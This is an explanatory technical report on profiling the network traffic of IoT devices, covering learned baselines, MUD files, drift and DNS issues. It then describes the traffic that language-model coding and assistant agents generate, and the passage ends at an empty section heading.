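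Some false alarms are unavoidable with this design because 2.5% of the training minutes lie outside the spheres. Sivanathan and colleagues therefore keep a running "consistency score" between 0.01 and 0.99 for each device. Each normal minute raises the odds, score/(1 − score), by about 0.6%, and each abnormal minute lowers them by 5%. The score falls from 0.5 to 0.01 after 90 abnormal minutes in a row and rises from 0.5 to 0.99 after 12 hours of normal traffic. It declines overall when more than about one minute in nine is abnormal.

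The score responded to two harmless changes in the group's recordings from 2016 and 2017. It dipped for a Triby speaker whenever one of the manufacturer's servers was down, then recovered. The second change came when a Dropcam returned with new firmware after three weeks offline. It sent packets of the usual size to its usual server, but less often, so its outgoing traffic fell from 1,896 to 1,120 bits per second. The camera's score fell to 0.01 and stayed close to that throughout January, until the researchers retrained the model with two weeks of the new traffic.

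The attack test used 10 devices and 200 attack sessions of about 10 minutes each. The attacks included packet floods and reflection attacks, in which an attacker tricks a device into sending traffic to a victim. After some tuning, the models detected 94.7% of attack minutes and wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless ones. That false positive rate is high, as it would mean about 115 false alarms per device per day if every flagged minute raised an alarm.

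The consistency score suppresses most of those false alarms, but it also hides short attacks. Ten abnormal minutes lower a score of 0.99 only to about 0.98. A Samsung camera's score fell to its minimum only during intense attacks on two days.

Detection also depended on what a device normally does. A Belkin motion sensor regularly exchanges messages with a phone app on the local network, so attacks from inside the network resembled its normal traffic. Before tuning, its model detected only 3% of the minutes in which a local attacker flooded the sensor with UDP packets.

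The researchers compared their clustering model with a random forest like the one they had used to identify devices, using a week of the Samsung camera's traffic. The clustering model detected 92.6% of the attack minutes, and the forest detected 34.6%. A forest trained to tell devices apart learns only the features that distinguish them, so it can miss large changes in other features. The forest correctly classified slightly more of the harmless minutes as normal, 98.0% compared with 94.7%.

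All these attacks were noisy. Even the slowest sent a packet every second, so the results say little about quieter intrusions.

### Declaring what is normal

A manufacturer doesn't need to infer which servers its light bulb contacts, because its own engineers chose them. In *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (2019), Lear, Droms and Romascanu define a standard way to pass this knowledge on to the owner's network. Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) is an Internet standard, also known as RFC 8520, and it works as follows:

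1. When a device joins a network, it sends a web address, its MUD URL. It can do this in its DHCP request, the message with which it asks for an IP address.
2. The router passes the URL to the MUD manager, a program on the local network that is also known as the MUD controller.
3. The manager downloads the MUD file from the manufacturer's server and checks its digital signature, which would no longer be valid if anyone had altered the file.
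4. The manager translates the file into access rules, and the router enforces them.

The standard's own example is a light bulb that people control remotely through one online service. The bulb has no reason to contact a news site, a printer or the refrigerator, and, as Lear and colleagues put it, "It has no social networking friends." In words, its rule might be:

*Allow the bulb to open connections to bulbs.example.com on TCP port 443, and allow the replies. Deny everything else.*

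The manufacturer does not know what else is on the owner's network, so a rule can also refer to a class of machines, such as "devices from the same manufacturer" or "the local network". The manager fills in the actual addresses. For example, a printer's file might let any machine print but allow only local ones to open the settings page.

MUD is not for general-purpose computers, because "their manufacturers cannot envision a specific communication pattern to describe". A laptop is therefore outside the standard's scope, whether or not it runs an AI agent, though a later section considers similar rules for agents. Lear and colleagues also exclude devices that have few uses but communicate very broadly. Even for a device within the scope, such as a light bulb, the file contains only suggestions, and the network's administrator decides which to enforce.

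Few manufacturers have adopted MUD. None of the 49 devices in the BehavIoT laboratory supported it four years after the standard appeared, and researchers still described adoption as limited in 2026.

### Writing the file from source code

One obstacle is writing the file, because the knowledge it requires may be spread across a company's firmware, cloud and network teams. A tool called MUDgee can generate a file from recorded traffic, but this requires monitoring the device for months, and the file will still omit any connection that did not occur in that time.

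*From Source Code to Network Profile* (Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a recording is to miss some of a device's normal connections. Its example is a device with 23 kinds of connection, each with a 95% chance of occurring at least once during the recording. The chance that all 23 occur is 0.95²³, or about 31%. If one of them is ten times rarer than the others, the paper's formula gives about 8% (the printed value, 0.838, should be 0.084). The missing connection might be the one the device uses to recover from a fault, and a router that enforced the incomplete file would block it.

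The AutoMUD tool instead reads the device's source code. It finds the networking code and uses language models to interpret it, for example to decide whether a constant is a port number and whether the program opens connections or waits for them. AutoMUD puts a number in a rule only if it can also trace the number's value in the source code without relying on a model's answer. Anything unresolved goes into a separate report for human review.

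The researchers tested AutoMUD on part of a Linux kernel together with the download programs curl and wget and the remote-login program OpenSSH. It produced all 92 rules in a reference file they had derived by hand. An average run took almost ten hours and used 60 million tokens, the units of text a language model processes.

They also planted five errors, such as treating an internal OpenSSH constant with the value 2 as port 2. Another language model found and corrected all five when given AutoMUD's record of the evidence behind each rule.

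The perfect score is weak evidence that AutoMUD would work on IoT devices, because none of these programs is the firmware of an IoT device. Curl downloads from whatever address its user gives it, so its source code shows which protocols and ports it can use but not which servers it will contact. A light bulb's firmware should contain the names of its servers, which would allow much stricter rules, but AutoMUD has not yet been shown to find these names in a complete device's code.

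### Stopping a device from borrowing another's file

A correct MUD file does not protect the network if it is applied to the wrong device. MUD URLs are public, and a DHCP request does not prove that the URL in it belongs to the sender. A hijacked bulb could therefore announce the URL of a camera from the same manufacturer if the camera's file permits more connections. The manager would download a genuine file with a valid signature and apply the camera's rules to the bulb. The standard also allows devices to send the URL in a certificate, but *FIDEM* (Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2026) found no available implementation that supports this.

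Their alternative, FIDEM, groups devices with identical network needs into classes. Every device in a class holds the same secret number K, and the MUD file contains a matching public value, X = K·G. Here G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure on which multiplying a point by a number is easy but recovering the number is practically impossible. The device proves that it knows K without revealing it:

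1. It picks a random number r and sends R = r·G along with its URL.
2. The manager downloads the file and replies with a random challenge, C.
3. The device computes H, a hash (a short digital digest) of R, X, C and the URL, and sends Z = r + H·K.
4. The manager computes the same H and checks that Z·G = R + H·X.

The equation holds for an honest device because Z·G = r·G + H·K·G. A bulb that announces the camera's URL doesn't have the camera's K, so it cannot compute the right Z. It also cannot reuse an old answer, because C changes every time.

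The whole exchange fits into the DHCP messages that a device already sends when it joins a network. On small ESP32 boards, which are typical hardware for cheap devices, it added about 5 milliseconds and 20 millijoules to ordinary DHCP. On one board, it was up to 21 times as fast as using certificates.

FIDEM assumes that attackers cannot read the key K from a device's memory. If they could read it from one camera, any hijacked device could pass as a camera of that class. FIDEM also does not detect a hijacked camera that announces its own URL, because that camera still has the right key.

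### Comparing the file with real traffic

Even for the right device, the rules may not fully match the traffic. An HP printer's file listed the server xmpp009.hpeprint.com, but in one recording the printer contacted xmpp006.hpeprint.com on the same port. A router that applied the rule exactly as written would have blocked a legitimate connection.

*Semantic Matching of Behavioral Primitives for MUD-Based IoT Device Identification* (Witt and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) studies such near-matches as a way to identify devices. It uses 28 MUD files containing 1,023 rules, and rewrites observed flows in the same form as the rules. An embedding model then turns each flow and rule into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. For each flow, the method finds the most similar rule in each file, then picks the file with the highest average similarity across all flows.

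They tested this on 810,490 flows from 26 devices. After ten flows per device, similarity matching identified 25 of the 26 devices and exact matching identified 18. With the full recordings, exact matching identified 25 and similarity matching 24. Similarity matching helped most when the recordings were short. In samples of 50 consecutive flows, it identified the device 75.6% of the time, compared with 63.3% for exact matching. When a sample contained no exact match, similarity matching still identified the device 39.7% of the time.

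These results are about identification. Similarity would be a risky basis for deciding which connections to allow, because an attacker can register a domain name that resembles the manufacturer's. Also, the MUDgee software generated the 28 files from traffic, so they are not manufacturers' declarations.

### What each kind of baseline misses

A learned baseline can include an existing compromise. Suppose malware on a camera was already contacting an attacker's server every ten minutes during the recording. BehavIoT would store this contact as another timer and raise an alarm only when someone removed the malware and the contacts stopped. A MUDgee file generated from the same recording would list the attacker's server as permitted, as Lotto and colleagues warn in their paper on AutoMUD.

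A manufacturer's declaration avoids this problem, but it permits any use of an allowed service, even by a thief who has the owner's password. Under a broad rule, such as one that allows every address under amazonaws.com, an attacker can also rent a server there and receive stolen data without breaking the rule.

| Event | Learned baseline | Manufacturer's MUD file |
|---|---|---|
| Malware was already active during the recording | Treats the malware's traffic as normal | Blocks it unless it uses an allowed service |
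| A bulb sends a few bytes to a new server | Unlikely to affect BehavIoT's scores or the clustering model | Blocks it |
| A camera falls silent | BehavIoT raises an alarm after five periods | No rule applies |
| A plug floods a server that it may contact | The clustering model would probably detect it | Allows it |
| A device contacts a genuine update server for the first time | May cause a false alarm | Allows it if the manufacturer listed the server |

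The two kinds of baseline fail in different cases, so combining them makes sense. Sivanathan and colleagues describe earlier work by Hamza and others that combines them to detect floods. Their method learns the usual activity of each flow that a device's MUD file permits, then checks departures from it for attacks. The combination could still miss a thief who watches a camera's video at an ordinary hour.

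Hu and colleagues propose using a learned baseline to draft the declaration. The TP-Link plug's three timers, with their destinations and protocols, could become a MUD profile once the manufacturer had checked them. The manufacturer could remove an attacker's server from the draft if it knew all the servers its firmware was supposed to contact.

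## When do IoT profiles stop being accurate?

A profile becomes less accurate as the device changes, and it may have been incomplete to begin with.

### Drift

Drift is change in a device's normal traffic over time. A firmware update can cause it, and so can a change to the manufacturer's servers, even if the device itself stays the same. Kolcun, Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting IoT Device Identification*, measured how much drift harms classifiers. They recorded 41 devices in one laboratory for 27 weeks and divided the recording into three periods of about nine weeks each. They trained each classifier on one period, then tested it on every week of the recording.

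The six classifiers included the two-stage one from UNSW that had reached 99.88% accuracy in its original test. All six had a lower average F1 outside the period they were trained on:

| Classifier | Data it uses | Average fall in F1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage classifier from UNSW | Ports, domain names, cipher suites and activity over one hour | 18 |
| Convolutional neural network | First 250 bytes of the first ten packets in a flow | 21 |
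| Random forest | Packet sizes over one second | 12 |
| Decision tree | Packet sizes over one second | 13 |
| Random forest | Statistics, ports and domain of one flow | 20 |
| Fully connected neural network | Statistics, ports and domain of one flow | 21 |

F1 fell by 17 points on average, and the largest fall was about 40 points after only a couple of weeks. These figures probably overstate the effect of drift, because the classifiers were tested on their own training data for the weeks inside each training period, where high scores are expected. But F1 also kept falling as the gap between training and testing grew, which the repeated data cannot explain. The scores of classifiers trained on different periods also rose and fell almost in parallel on the same later weeks, which suggests that the traffic itself had changed.

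Kolcun and colleagues found no obvious cause for the loss of accuracy and left the question for later work. They installed no updates by hand, but some devices may have updated themselves. The devices were idle most of the time, so the researchers expect classifiers to lose accuracy faster in real homes. They also conclude that a fixed classifier cannot serve different homes, but all their data came from one laboratory, so it can only show how accuracy changes over time.

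They propose updating the classifier on the home router continually with new traffic, but they did not test this. It would have been difficult with some of their classifiers, because the random forests that used flow statistics took up 100 to 150 gigabytes each, far more than a home router can hold.

### Keeping a classifier up to date

*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* tests regular updating of device identification models over two years. It trains a random forest on port 443 traffic from late 2021, covering 21 device types, then runs the model on traffic from 2022 and 2023. The model's macro F1 was 0.974 at the start and began to decline around the middle of 2022. Six device types remained recognizable throughout, 11 became harder to recognize, and four became harder to recognize but later recovered.

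One of the four was a JVCKENWOOD hub, which the forest often misidentified from February to August 2023. Accuracy then recovered because the hub's traffic changed again, to a new pattern that happened to fall within the range the forest assigned to the hub. A recovery in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a device has returned to its old behaviour.

When the researchers labelled all the new traffic every week and retrained the forest, the decline almost disappeared. This required about 33,000 labelled flows per week. Labelling is easy in a laboratory, where researchers know which device has which address, but an internet provider would have to find out what its customers own. The researchers therefore also tried labelling a random 0.1% of the flows, about 33 per week across all 21 types, which kept the average F1 at 0.897.

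The researchers built a detector to select unusual flows for labelling. It flags a flow when any of its features is outside the usual range for the device the forest predicted. Retraining on the flagged flows gave an F1 of 0.917, but it required labels for 2.7% of all flows, and the detector sometimes missed much of a device's new behaviour. At the end of July 2022, F1 for a Google Nest Mini speaker fell from 0.94 to 0.45 in a week. It fell to 0.39 the next week despite retraining, because the flagged flows covered only part of the speaker's new traffic.

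Choosing flows at random also did slightly better when the number of labels was the same. Labelling the 0.1% of flows with the lowest confidence gave an F1 of 0.885. The detector was more useful for deciding how many flows to label each week. This reduced the number of labels by 17% and lowered F1 only from 0.897 to 0.893.

Retraining only when necessary is harder, because some changes in traffic don't reduce accuracy. APNIC's *Reliable IoT network traffic inference* (2025), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes a classifier trained on four devices' traffic from 2019 and 2020. In November 2022, one device's largest packets changed to a size the classifier associated with other devices, and accuracy for that device dropped until October 2023. Another device's packets also changed considerably, but they stayed within that device's own range, so accuracy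 for it did not drop.

A classifier can also become inaccurate without any visible change in the overall traffic. For example, if two devices swapped their usual packet sizes, a classifier that relied on packet size would misidentify both. The operator would need at least a few labelled flows to detect this.

### Connections that occur only when something fails

A longer recording will eventually include a connection that is merely rare. But some connections occur only when another connection fails, and a device on a healthy network may never make them. De Keersmaeker, Van Boxem and colleagues (2025), in *The Forest Behind the Tree*, provoked such connections on purpose:

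1. An automated phone performs an action, such as switching on a plug, 20 times. Software records the traffic of both the phone and the device.
2. The software keeps the flows that occur every time the action succeeds.
3. A firewall blocks one of these flows, and the phone repeats the action another 20 times.
4. The software stores any new flows as branches below the blocked one. It then blocks a new flow together with everything above it in the tree, and continues until it finds nothing new or the action fails.

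Each round takes about 40 minutes, mostly because of random pauses that keep background traffic on a timer from appearing in every recording.

The researchers tested four plugs, three cameras and three bulbs, some of them with several apps, for a total of 26 scenarios. They found 138 different flows, and 27 of these (20%) appeared only after they blocked some of the traffic. More than half of the scenarios had at least one such flow.

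These flows gave a phone another way to control a TP-Link HS110 plug. The phone normally sends commands directly to port 9999 on the plug. When the firewall blocked that TCP connection, the phone contacted n-wap.tplinkcloud.com and the plug opened an encrypted connection to 79.125.56.92, an address for which the software had no name. The command then travelled through the internet instead of the home network.

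If a router learned its allowlist (the destinations it permits) from this plug's ordinary traffic, it would block the fallback connection just when the owner needed it. A system that only raised alarms would raise one about an unknown server when the cause was a harmless network fault.

The 20% figure covers only actions started by a user, and it includes flows from the phone. De Keersmaeker and colleagues did not study heartbeats or other background traffic. Blocking a connection also imitates only one kind of failure, and a device might behave differently if its server replied with an error. The D-Link camera and the SmartThings outlet had no fallback flows, and the two Tuya-based devices had almost none, partly because they depend on the manufacturer's cloud for nearly everything.

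### Devices whose ports keep changing

How long an operator must record a device depends on the device. *Policy Certification and Verification for Cybersecurity in the Internet of Things*, Mandalari's article for the European internet registry RIPE, reports how long it took to observe all the ports that various devices used. The article mentions 18 devices, but its table covers 17. One day was enough for both cameras, all four bulbs and the only sensor. The six smart plugs took 14 days on average and up to 27. Some devices were still using new ports in the final week.

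Plugs are the least predictable devices, which is odd because they do almost nothing, and Mandalari does not explain why. Some plugs may choose ports at random for certain connections, as the cameras in the backend-service study did when they streamed video directly to a phone. If so, the number of ports would be a poor measure of how many services a plug needs.

A device's category is also a poor predictor of how long any one product needs to be recorded. The four hubs took 6.25 days on average, with a minimum of one and a maximum of 22, so three must have taken one day each. At least one of the plugs also needed only a day. An operator would do better to keep recording each device until new ports stop appearing than to set a fixed period for all plugs or all hubs.

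### Speakers and televisions

The traffic of smart speakers and televisions depends partly on what people ask for. A television contacts one company's servers when someone watches Netflix and another's when someone opens a different app, so its profile reflects how the household uses it as well as the device itself.

Mazhar and Shafiq (2020), in *Characterizing Smart Home IoT Traffic in the Wild*, measured this in 220 homes in one American metropolitan area. They collected flow records from the home gateways for 19 days in February 2018, and counted the different hosts (named servers) that each category of device contacted:

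| Category | Devices | Different hosts contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Televisions and streaming devices | 78 | 9,684 |
| Voice assistants (Amazon Echo and Google Home) | 28 | 2,091 |
| Cameras | 16 | 708 |
| Home automation, such as thermostats | 16 | 185 |

Televisions contacted 52 times as many hosts as home-automation devices did. There were about five times as many televisions, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Televisions were also busiest in the evening, while cameras and thermostats were about equally active at all hours.

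Mazhar and Shafiq generated a MUD file from each device's first 72 hours of traffic and checked how much of its later traffic the file would have allowed. For home-automation devices, the share was 100% for long periods. For televisions, voice assistants and game consoles, it fluctuated between 85% and 95%. If a television opened 1,000 flows in a day, a router enforcing its file would block 50 to 150 of them, probably mostly for things its owner had asked for. The share was lowest for wearables, falling to 64% on one day and 72% on another because of Apple Watches.

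These numbers are from 2018, but newer devices also contact many servers. In Mandalari's laboratory, a Roku streaming stick contacted one destination that it needed for its main functions and 120 that it did not. Two Echo Dot speakers each needed two destinations and contacted more than 45 others. Most of the unnecessary destinations appeared within the first few days. But scripts operated these devices by repeating a fixed set of actions, and a family would use them less regularly.

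An operator can still build a baseline for the periodic traffic of a speaker or television, such as its heartbeat messages. The rest of the device's traffic is harder to baseline because an unfamiliar server may belong to an attacker or to a new music service.

### Destinations that an observer cannot name

Shared hosting makes destinations less informative for all kinds of devices. In the 220 American homes, Google's and Amazon's networks accounted for 60% to 90% of the traffic of televisions, speakers, voice assistants and home-automation devices. That share may have changed since 2018, but manufacturers still rely on the same kind of hosting. De Keersmaeker and colleagues tried to convert server addresses into names but gave up because most of the addresses belonged to large cloud providers and the results were meaningless.

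Even full server names may not distinguish similar products. *Early-Stage IoT Device Identification Using Passive Network Traffic Analysis* reports few errors overall, and most involve mistaking one device for another from the same manufacturer or one that depends on similar online services.

Names cause a different problem for allowlists. A MUD file usually lists names, while a firewall sees only addresses, so the MUD manager has to look up each name and permit the addresses it receives. Richardson and Pan (2025), in *Operational Considerations for Use of DNS in Internet of Things (IoT) Devices*, a best-practice document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), explain how this can go wrong:

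- Large services return different addresses to different askers, often depending on location. The device may receive an address that the manager never saw, and the firewall then blocks a legitimate connection.
- A device may ask its manufacturer's server for an update and receive a download link with a name chosen by a content-delivery network. The manufacturer cannot list that name in advance.
- Some storage providers serve all their customers under one name. A rule that permits this name also lets a hijacked device reach the storage of every other customer.

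Richardson and Pan advise manufacturers to use names they control and point those names at the hosting company. They also advise that devices use the DNS resolver the local network assigns, because the manager can then query the same resolver and receive the same addresses.

Many devices have bypassed the local resolver. In 2018, 98% of the voice assistants and about 70% of the televisions in the American homes sent queries to Google's public DNS servers, whose addresses were built into the devices. A gateway can read such queries if they are unencrypted, but it cannot filter them at its own resolver. Losty, Mishra and colleagues tested 35 consumer devices between August 2023 and December 2025 and, in *From Lookup to Lockdown*, criticize their continued reliance on built-in resolvers.

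Encrypted DNS has so far had little effect on IoT profiling because hardly any devices use it. Losty and colleagues tested 35 devices for secure DNS, which covers encrypted queries and digitally signed answers, and none passed.

*IoT DNS Security and Privacy Guidelines* (Mishra, Losty et al., 2026), an IETF working draft from July, recommends encrypted DNS wherever a device can support it. It would forbid devices to fall back on built-in resolvers, and it recommends irregular intervals between repeated lookups so that observers cannot recognize a device by its timing. A bulb that followed this advice would no longer send a query exactly every five minutes, so a classifier could no longer use that interval to identify it.

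The same draft asks manufacturers to tell network operators which domain names their devices need. If manufacturers followed the whole draft, devices would be harder for outsiders to identify, and the operator of the owner's network could restrict them more easily. An operator that runs the resolver would still see which names a device looks up.

Encrypted Client Hello would hide the server name in the handshake too, but most IoT devices probably cannot use it yet, because they still rely on TLS 1.2.

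Profiling could still use traffic shape if the names were hidden. The random forest in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* used only traffic shape, and it worked well at first but needed regular retraining. Hiding the names would therefore make profiling harder to maintain, but probably would not end it.

### Several devices behind one address

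A profile also becomes unreliable when an observer attributes several devices' traffic to one, which can happen even at a home gateway. In 54% of the 220 American homes, Mazhar and Shafiq found no smart-home device connected directly to the monitored gateway. Some of these homes may have had no such devices, but others probably had a second router that hid them.

Hubs have a similar effect. A bulb that uses Zigbee has no IP address of its own, so only the traffic of the hub that controls it is visible at the gateway. De Keersmaeker and colleagues had to profile the hub instead of the bulb. If the owner then connects a lock and two sensors to the same hub, its traffic may change even though the hub is working as before.

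Devices that share an address can sometimes still be identified. *A Datagram Extension to DNS over QUIC* (2025) cites IoTFinder, a system by Perdisci and colleagues that uses unencrypted DNS queries to recognize devices behind NAT, sometimes down to the model. A query for a distinctive domain name can show that a certain camera is in the house, but a provider that cannot separate the camera's traffic from other devices' traffic will find it much harder to describe what is normal for the camera.

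### Conditions for a useful profile

These failures imply four conditions, which a later section applies to language-model agents:

- The subject has few functions, and its user cannot easily add more. In practice, new ports and destinations should stop appearing after a few weeks of recording.
- It changes slowly compared with the time an operator needs to notice a change, obtain labels and update the profile.
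- The observer can tell which services it contacts, either by reading their names in the traffic or by running the resolver.
- Each address belongs to one subject, or the observer has some other way to separate the traffic.

How strictly the conditions apply depends on what the profile is for. To identify a television, an operator needs only a few stable features that other devices lack, such as regular contact with one of the manufacturer's servers, and it doesn't matter what the owner watches. An allowlist has to include every legitimate connection, so a new app or an unrecorded fallback can stop the television from working properly. Gaps matter less in a baseline that only raises alarms, because an unfamiliar but harmless connection takes up some of the operator's time but doesn't interrupt the device.

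## What network traffic does a language-model agent produce?

An agent's traffic depends partly on its software, which behaves much like the firmware that determines a smart plug's traffic, and partly on what its user has asked it to do.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on a laptop to move a program to the new version of a library. The run might go like this:

1. The developer types the task into a terminal. Nothing leaves the laptop yet.
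2. The agent makes its first model call. The laptop looks up the model provider's address, opens a TLS connection and uploads the task, the agent's standing instructions and a description of each tool. The reply arrives in many small pieces, because the provider sends the text while the model is still generating it.
3. The reply requests a file. The agent's software reads it from the disk, which causes no traffic.
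4. The second model call contains everything from the first, plus the file. This time the model requests the library's upgrade guide, so the laptop looks up the documentation site's name, connects to it and downloads a page.
5. The third model call adds the text of the guide. The model requests a command that installs the new version and runs the program's tests. The package manager, which is a separate program, connects to a package registry and downloads the library along with any other packages it needs.
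6. The fourth model call adds the test results. The model replies that the work is done, and the loop ends.

An observer at the gateway would see four exchanges with the model provider, one visit to a documentation site and a download from a registry. The file read would appear only as a short gap in the traffic. But the agent sends the file's contents with the next model call, so even a tool that doesn't use the network makes a later upload larger.

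Real runs vary a lot in length. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each task led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls on average, but the median task needed only two tool calls and one in ten needed 30 or more. A typical model reply took about six seconds and a typical tool call 0.3 seconds. The agent was waiting for a person for 92% of the total session time, so the traffic comes in clusters separated by long gaps.

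### How much data goes each way

Most of a typical model call repeats earlier context. The median call in TraceLab reused about 119,000 tokens of it, added 875 new ones and produced 214. Providers cache the earlier context to save computation, but Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, points out that the client still has to send the bytes.

In chat tests, Bouazizi, who works for the chip maker Qualcomm, also found that each input token added 4.4 to 5.4 bytes to the request. Each token of a streamed reply added about 400 to 440 bytes, because the provider wraps every small piece of text in labels and other metadata. At those rates, the median call in TraceLab would upload 530 to 650 kB and download about 90 kB. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two different sets of systems. The real upload is probably smaller for Claude Code, which, according to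 Anthropic, compresses its requests. In about a tenth of the sessions, the agent also replaced a long context with a summary at least once, which would make its uploads shrink abruptly.

An agent with a shorter context can download more than it uploads. Bouazizi analyses 200 turns of a personal-assistant agent that ran on a local machine and used a hosted model. Over the internet, the agent sent 176 kB and received 354 kB per turn, using an average of 2.5 flows. However, the draft standards report containing these measurements also records an initial finding that agent traffic is upload-heavy. Bouazizi says this finding needs to be kept separate from the measured volumes.

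Where the traffic was captured mattered even more. The agent received about 4 kB per turn and returned 50 kB on the local channel through which the test program gave it tasks. Anyone who recorded only that channel would miss nearly all of the agent's uploads.

For *From Prompts to Packets*, Montieri, Nascita and Pescapè (2025) recorded 60 hours of traffic from the ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini chatbot apps on Android phones. Downloads made up 65% to 97% of the volume, depending on the app and on whether people asked for text or images. The personal assistant's share was 67%, near the bottom of that range.

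### Cisco's measurements

Cisco's *AI Impact on Wide Area Networks* (2026) has the most widely applicable figures on traffic direction. It uses live traffic from internet providers, measured with a monitoring product that Cisco sells. About 9% of flows to and from AI models uploaded more data than they downloaded, compared with about 0.5% of ordinary web flows. The median AI flow downloaded 21 times as much as it uploaded, compared with 145 times for the median web flow. AI flows also lasted twice as long and ran at about a tenth of the speed, because a model generates its text gradually. The AI flows include every use of a hosted model, so many of them probably came from chatbots rather than agents.

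Cisco also states that an agent produces up to 450% more traffic than a person doing the same task, and that about 70% of this traffic consists of model calls. Both numbers come from one example, in which Open Deep Research, an agent from the software company LangChain, gathered public information about Cisco from 44 websites and generated 26.8 MB of traffic.

The report's diagram of this run shows six transfers: 11 MB, 3.8 MB, 5.9 MB twice and 74 kB twice. The agent reached the web through a proxy, so the repeated figures are probably the same web traffic counted on both sides of the proxy. The other two transfers, 14.8 MB in total, would then be model calls. If a person would have generated this web traffic only once, about 6 MB, the agent's total was about 450% *of* the person's, which is only 350% *more*. Model calls would account for 71% of the extra traffic and 55% of the total.

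The figure for a person also looks low. Six megabytes over 44 websites is about 135 kB per site, and an ordinary browser would have loaded images and scripts as well. The example shows that model calls can produce more traffic than everything an agent reads, but it doesn't show how much traffic agents add in general.

### The constant part

Some of an agent's traffic recurs whatever the task. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* lists the servers that Claude Code needs, including these:

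| Server | Purpose |
|---|---|
| api.anthropic.com | Model calls |
| claude.ai and platform.claude.com | Signing in |
| downloads.claude.ai | Installation, updates and plugins |
| raw.githubusercontent.com | Release notes and plugin statistics |

Claude Code also sends telemetry, operational data such as response times and error rates. Anthropic now lists two servers of the monitoring company Datadog for this purpose, and users can turn the telemetry off. The documentation for OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, describes a daily update check that sends the program's version, the operating system and the processor type. An operator could record this check the same way as an Echo speaker's daily search for updates.

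This part of the traffic resembles an IoT device's, and it can drift in the same way. Before version 2.1.116, Claude Code fetched its updates from storage.googleapis.com, a Google address that many unrelated services share. Later versions use Anthropic's own download server, so an allowlist written for the earlier versions would have blocked the later versions' updates.

Connections to some of the constant servers are also ambiguous. Anyone can publish files on raw.githubusercontent.com through the code-hosting service GitHub, so a connection to it might come from Claude Code loading its release notes or from a task downloading someone's program.

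### The part set by the task

Anthropic's *Network requirements* draws the same distinction for Claude Science, a research app. The app connects to a "small, fixed set of domains" for signing in, model calls and literature search. When it runs analysis code, it also connects to a larger set of package and research sites, which users can adjust.

GitHub's default allowlist for its Copilot coding agent gives an idea of what programming tasks commonly require. Besides the servers that Copilot always needs, GitHub permits:

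- package repositories for operating systems such as Debian and Ubuntu
- registries of containers, which are ready-made software environments
- package registries for 12 programming languages
- certificate authorities, which the agent's computer may contact to check a server's certificate
- the servers from which one of its tools downloads web browsers.

All of these supply or verify software. A task may also require access to a news site, a customer's website or a company's own database, and no general list could include those in advance. The personal assistant in Bouazizi's data contacted 28 destinations in 200 turns.

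Agent traffic varies by task in volume as well as destination. In *ANT*, a dataset of agent traffic recorded by Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), runs that produced code and similar work averaged about 40 flows and 65 MB. Runs that answered general questions averaged more flows (88) but less data (16 MB).

Even a record of which tools an agent used would not be enough to predict its connections. In TraceLab, the tools for running commands, reading files and editing files accounted for over 80% of Claude Code's tool calls. Reading and editing files normally need no connection, but a command might list the files in a folder, download a dataset or start a program that opens its own connections.

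### Fetching a single page

An agent's software can carry out a given action in a very regular way, even if the choice of action is hard to predict. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026), who works in Cisco's developer programme, set up a small documentation site and gave nine coding agents the same prompt, which asked them to get the documentation from the site's address. Borysenko tested each agent three times in February and March 2026 and logged every request to the site.

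| Agents | Requests per prompt | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Aider, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode, Windsurf | 1 | Downloaded the page |
| Antigravity, Cursor | 2 | Asked for the page's headers first, then downloaded it |
| Junie | 3 | Downloaded several pages in turn |
| Cline | 4 | Downloaded the page and searched for machine-readable descriptions of the programming interface |

These counts were the same in all three trials. Six chatbot services, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, made one or two requests each, and their counts also stayed the same.

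Three trials are few for any one product. An agent that departed from its usual count one time in five would still show no change across three trials about 51% of the time. But none of the 45 trials across the 15 products showed a deviation, which suggests that the products handled this action quite consistently.

The test was also easy to repeat because the prompt contained the address and the site required no login or scripts. If Borysenko had asked a question without giving an address, the agents might have chosen different sites each time. A more complicated site could also have produced more traffic from Aider and OpenCode, which use a full browser and can run a page's scripts. Most of the others download only what the server sends for the page itself.

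These are the requests that the website's server received. An observer on the network might count fewer flows, because several requests can share one connection.

### Where a tool runs

Actions that look alike to the user can produce quite different network traffic. Li and colleagues recorded Claude Code's traffic while it used a DeepSeek model to answer a question. Bursts of traffic appeared near the start of each step. When the agent searched the web, most of the traffic went to the model provider, because the provider runs the search. When it fetched a specific page, the recording also contained DNS lookups and a download from the website.

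An observer of such a run could learn which site the agent read but not that it had searched for anything, because the provider's servers would have contacted the search engine from outside the user's network.

Fetching a page can involve another connection. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code first sends the site's name to api.anthropic.com, which checks it against a list of unsafe sites. The agent keeps the answer for five minutes, so fetching a second page from the same site within that time would not require another check.

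Because the download starts from the user's computer, the agent can also reach anything that computer can. McCanna, in *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, notes that this includes services on the local network. An internet provider would not see requests to those services.

Chatbot services typically fetch pages from their own servers. In Borysenko's test, the requests from all six chatbots appeared to come from the provider's side, so a user's gateway would have recorded only the traffic between the user and the chatbot. Some agents run entirely on the provider's side. Claude Code on the web works in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, so what it downloads reaches the user's network only if the user later copies the results there.

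Other tools run on the same machine as the agent. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Canale and Soulis (2026) explain in *Detecting Shadow AI* that an MCP server can be a program that the agent starts on the user's computer. The agent and the server then exchange messages without using the network. If the server looks something up in an online calendar, the observer sees a connection to the calendar service, but only monitoring software on the computer could link that connection to the agent. If the MCP server is remote, the tool call itself crosses the network.

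### Routes from the agent to its model

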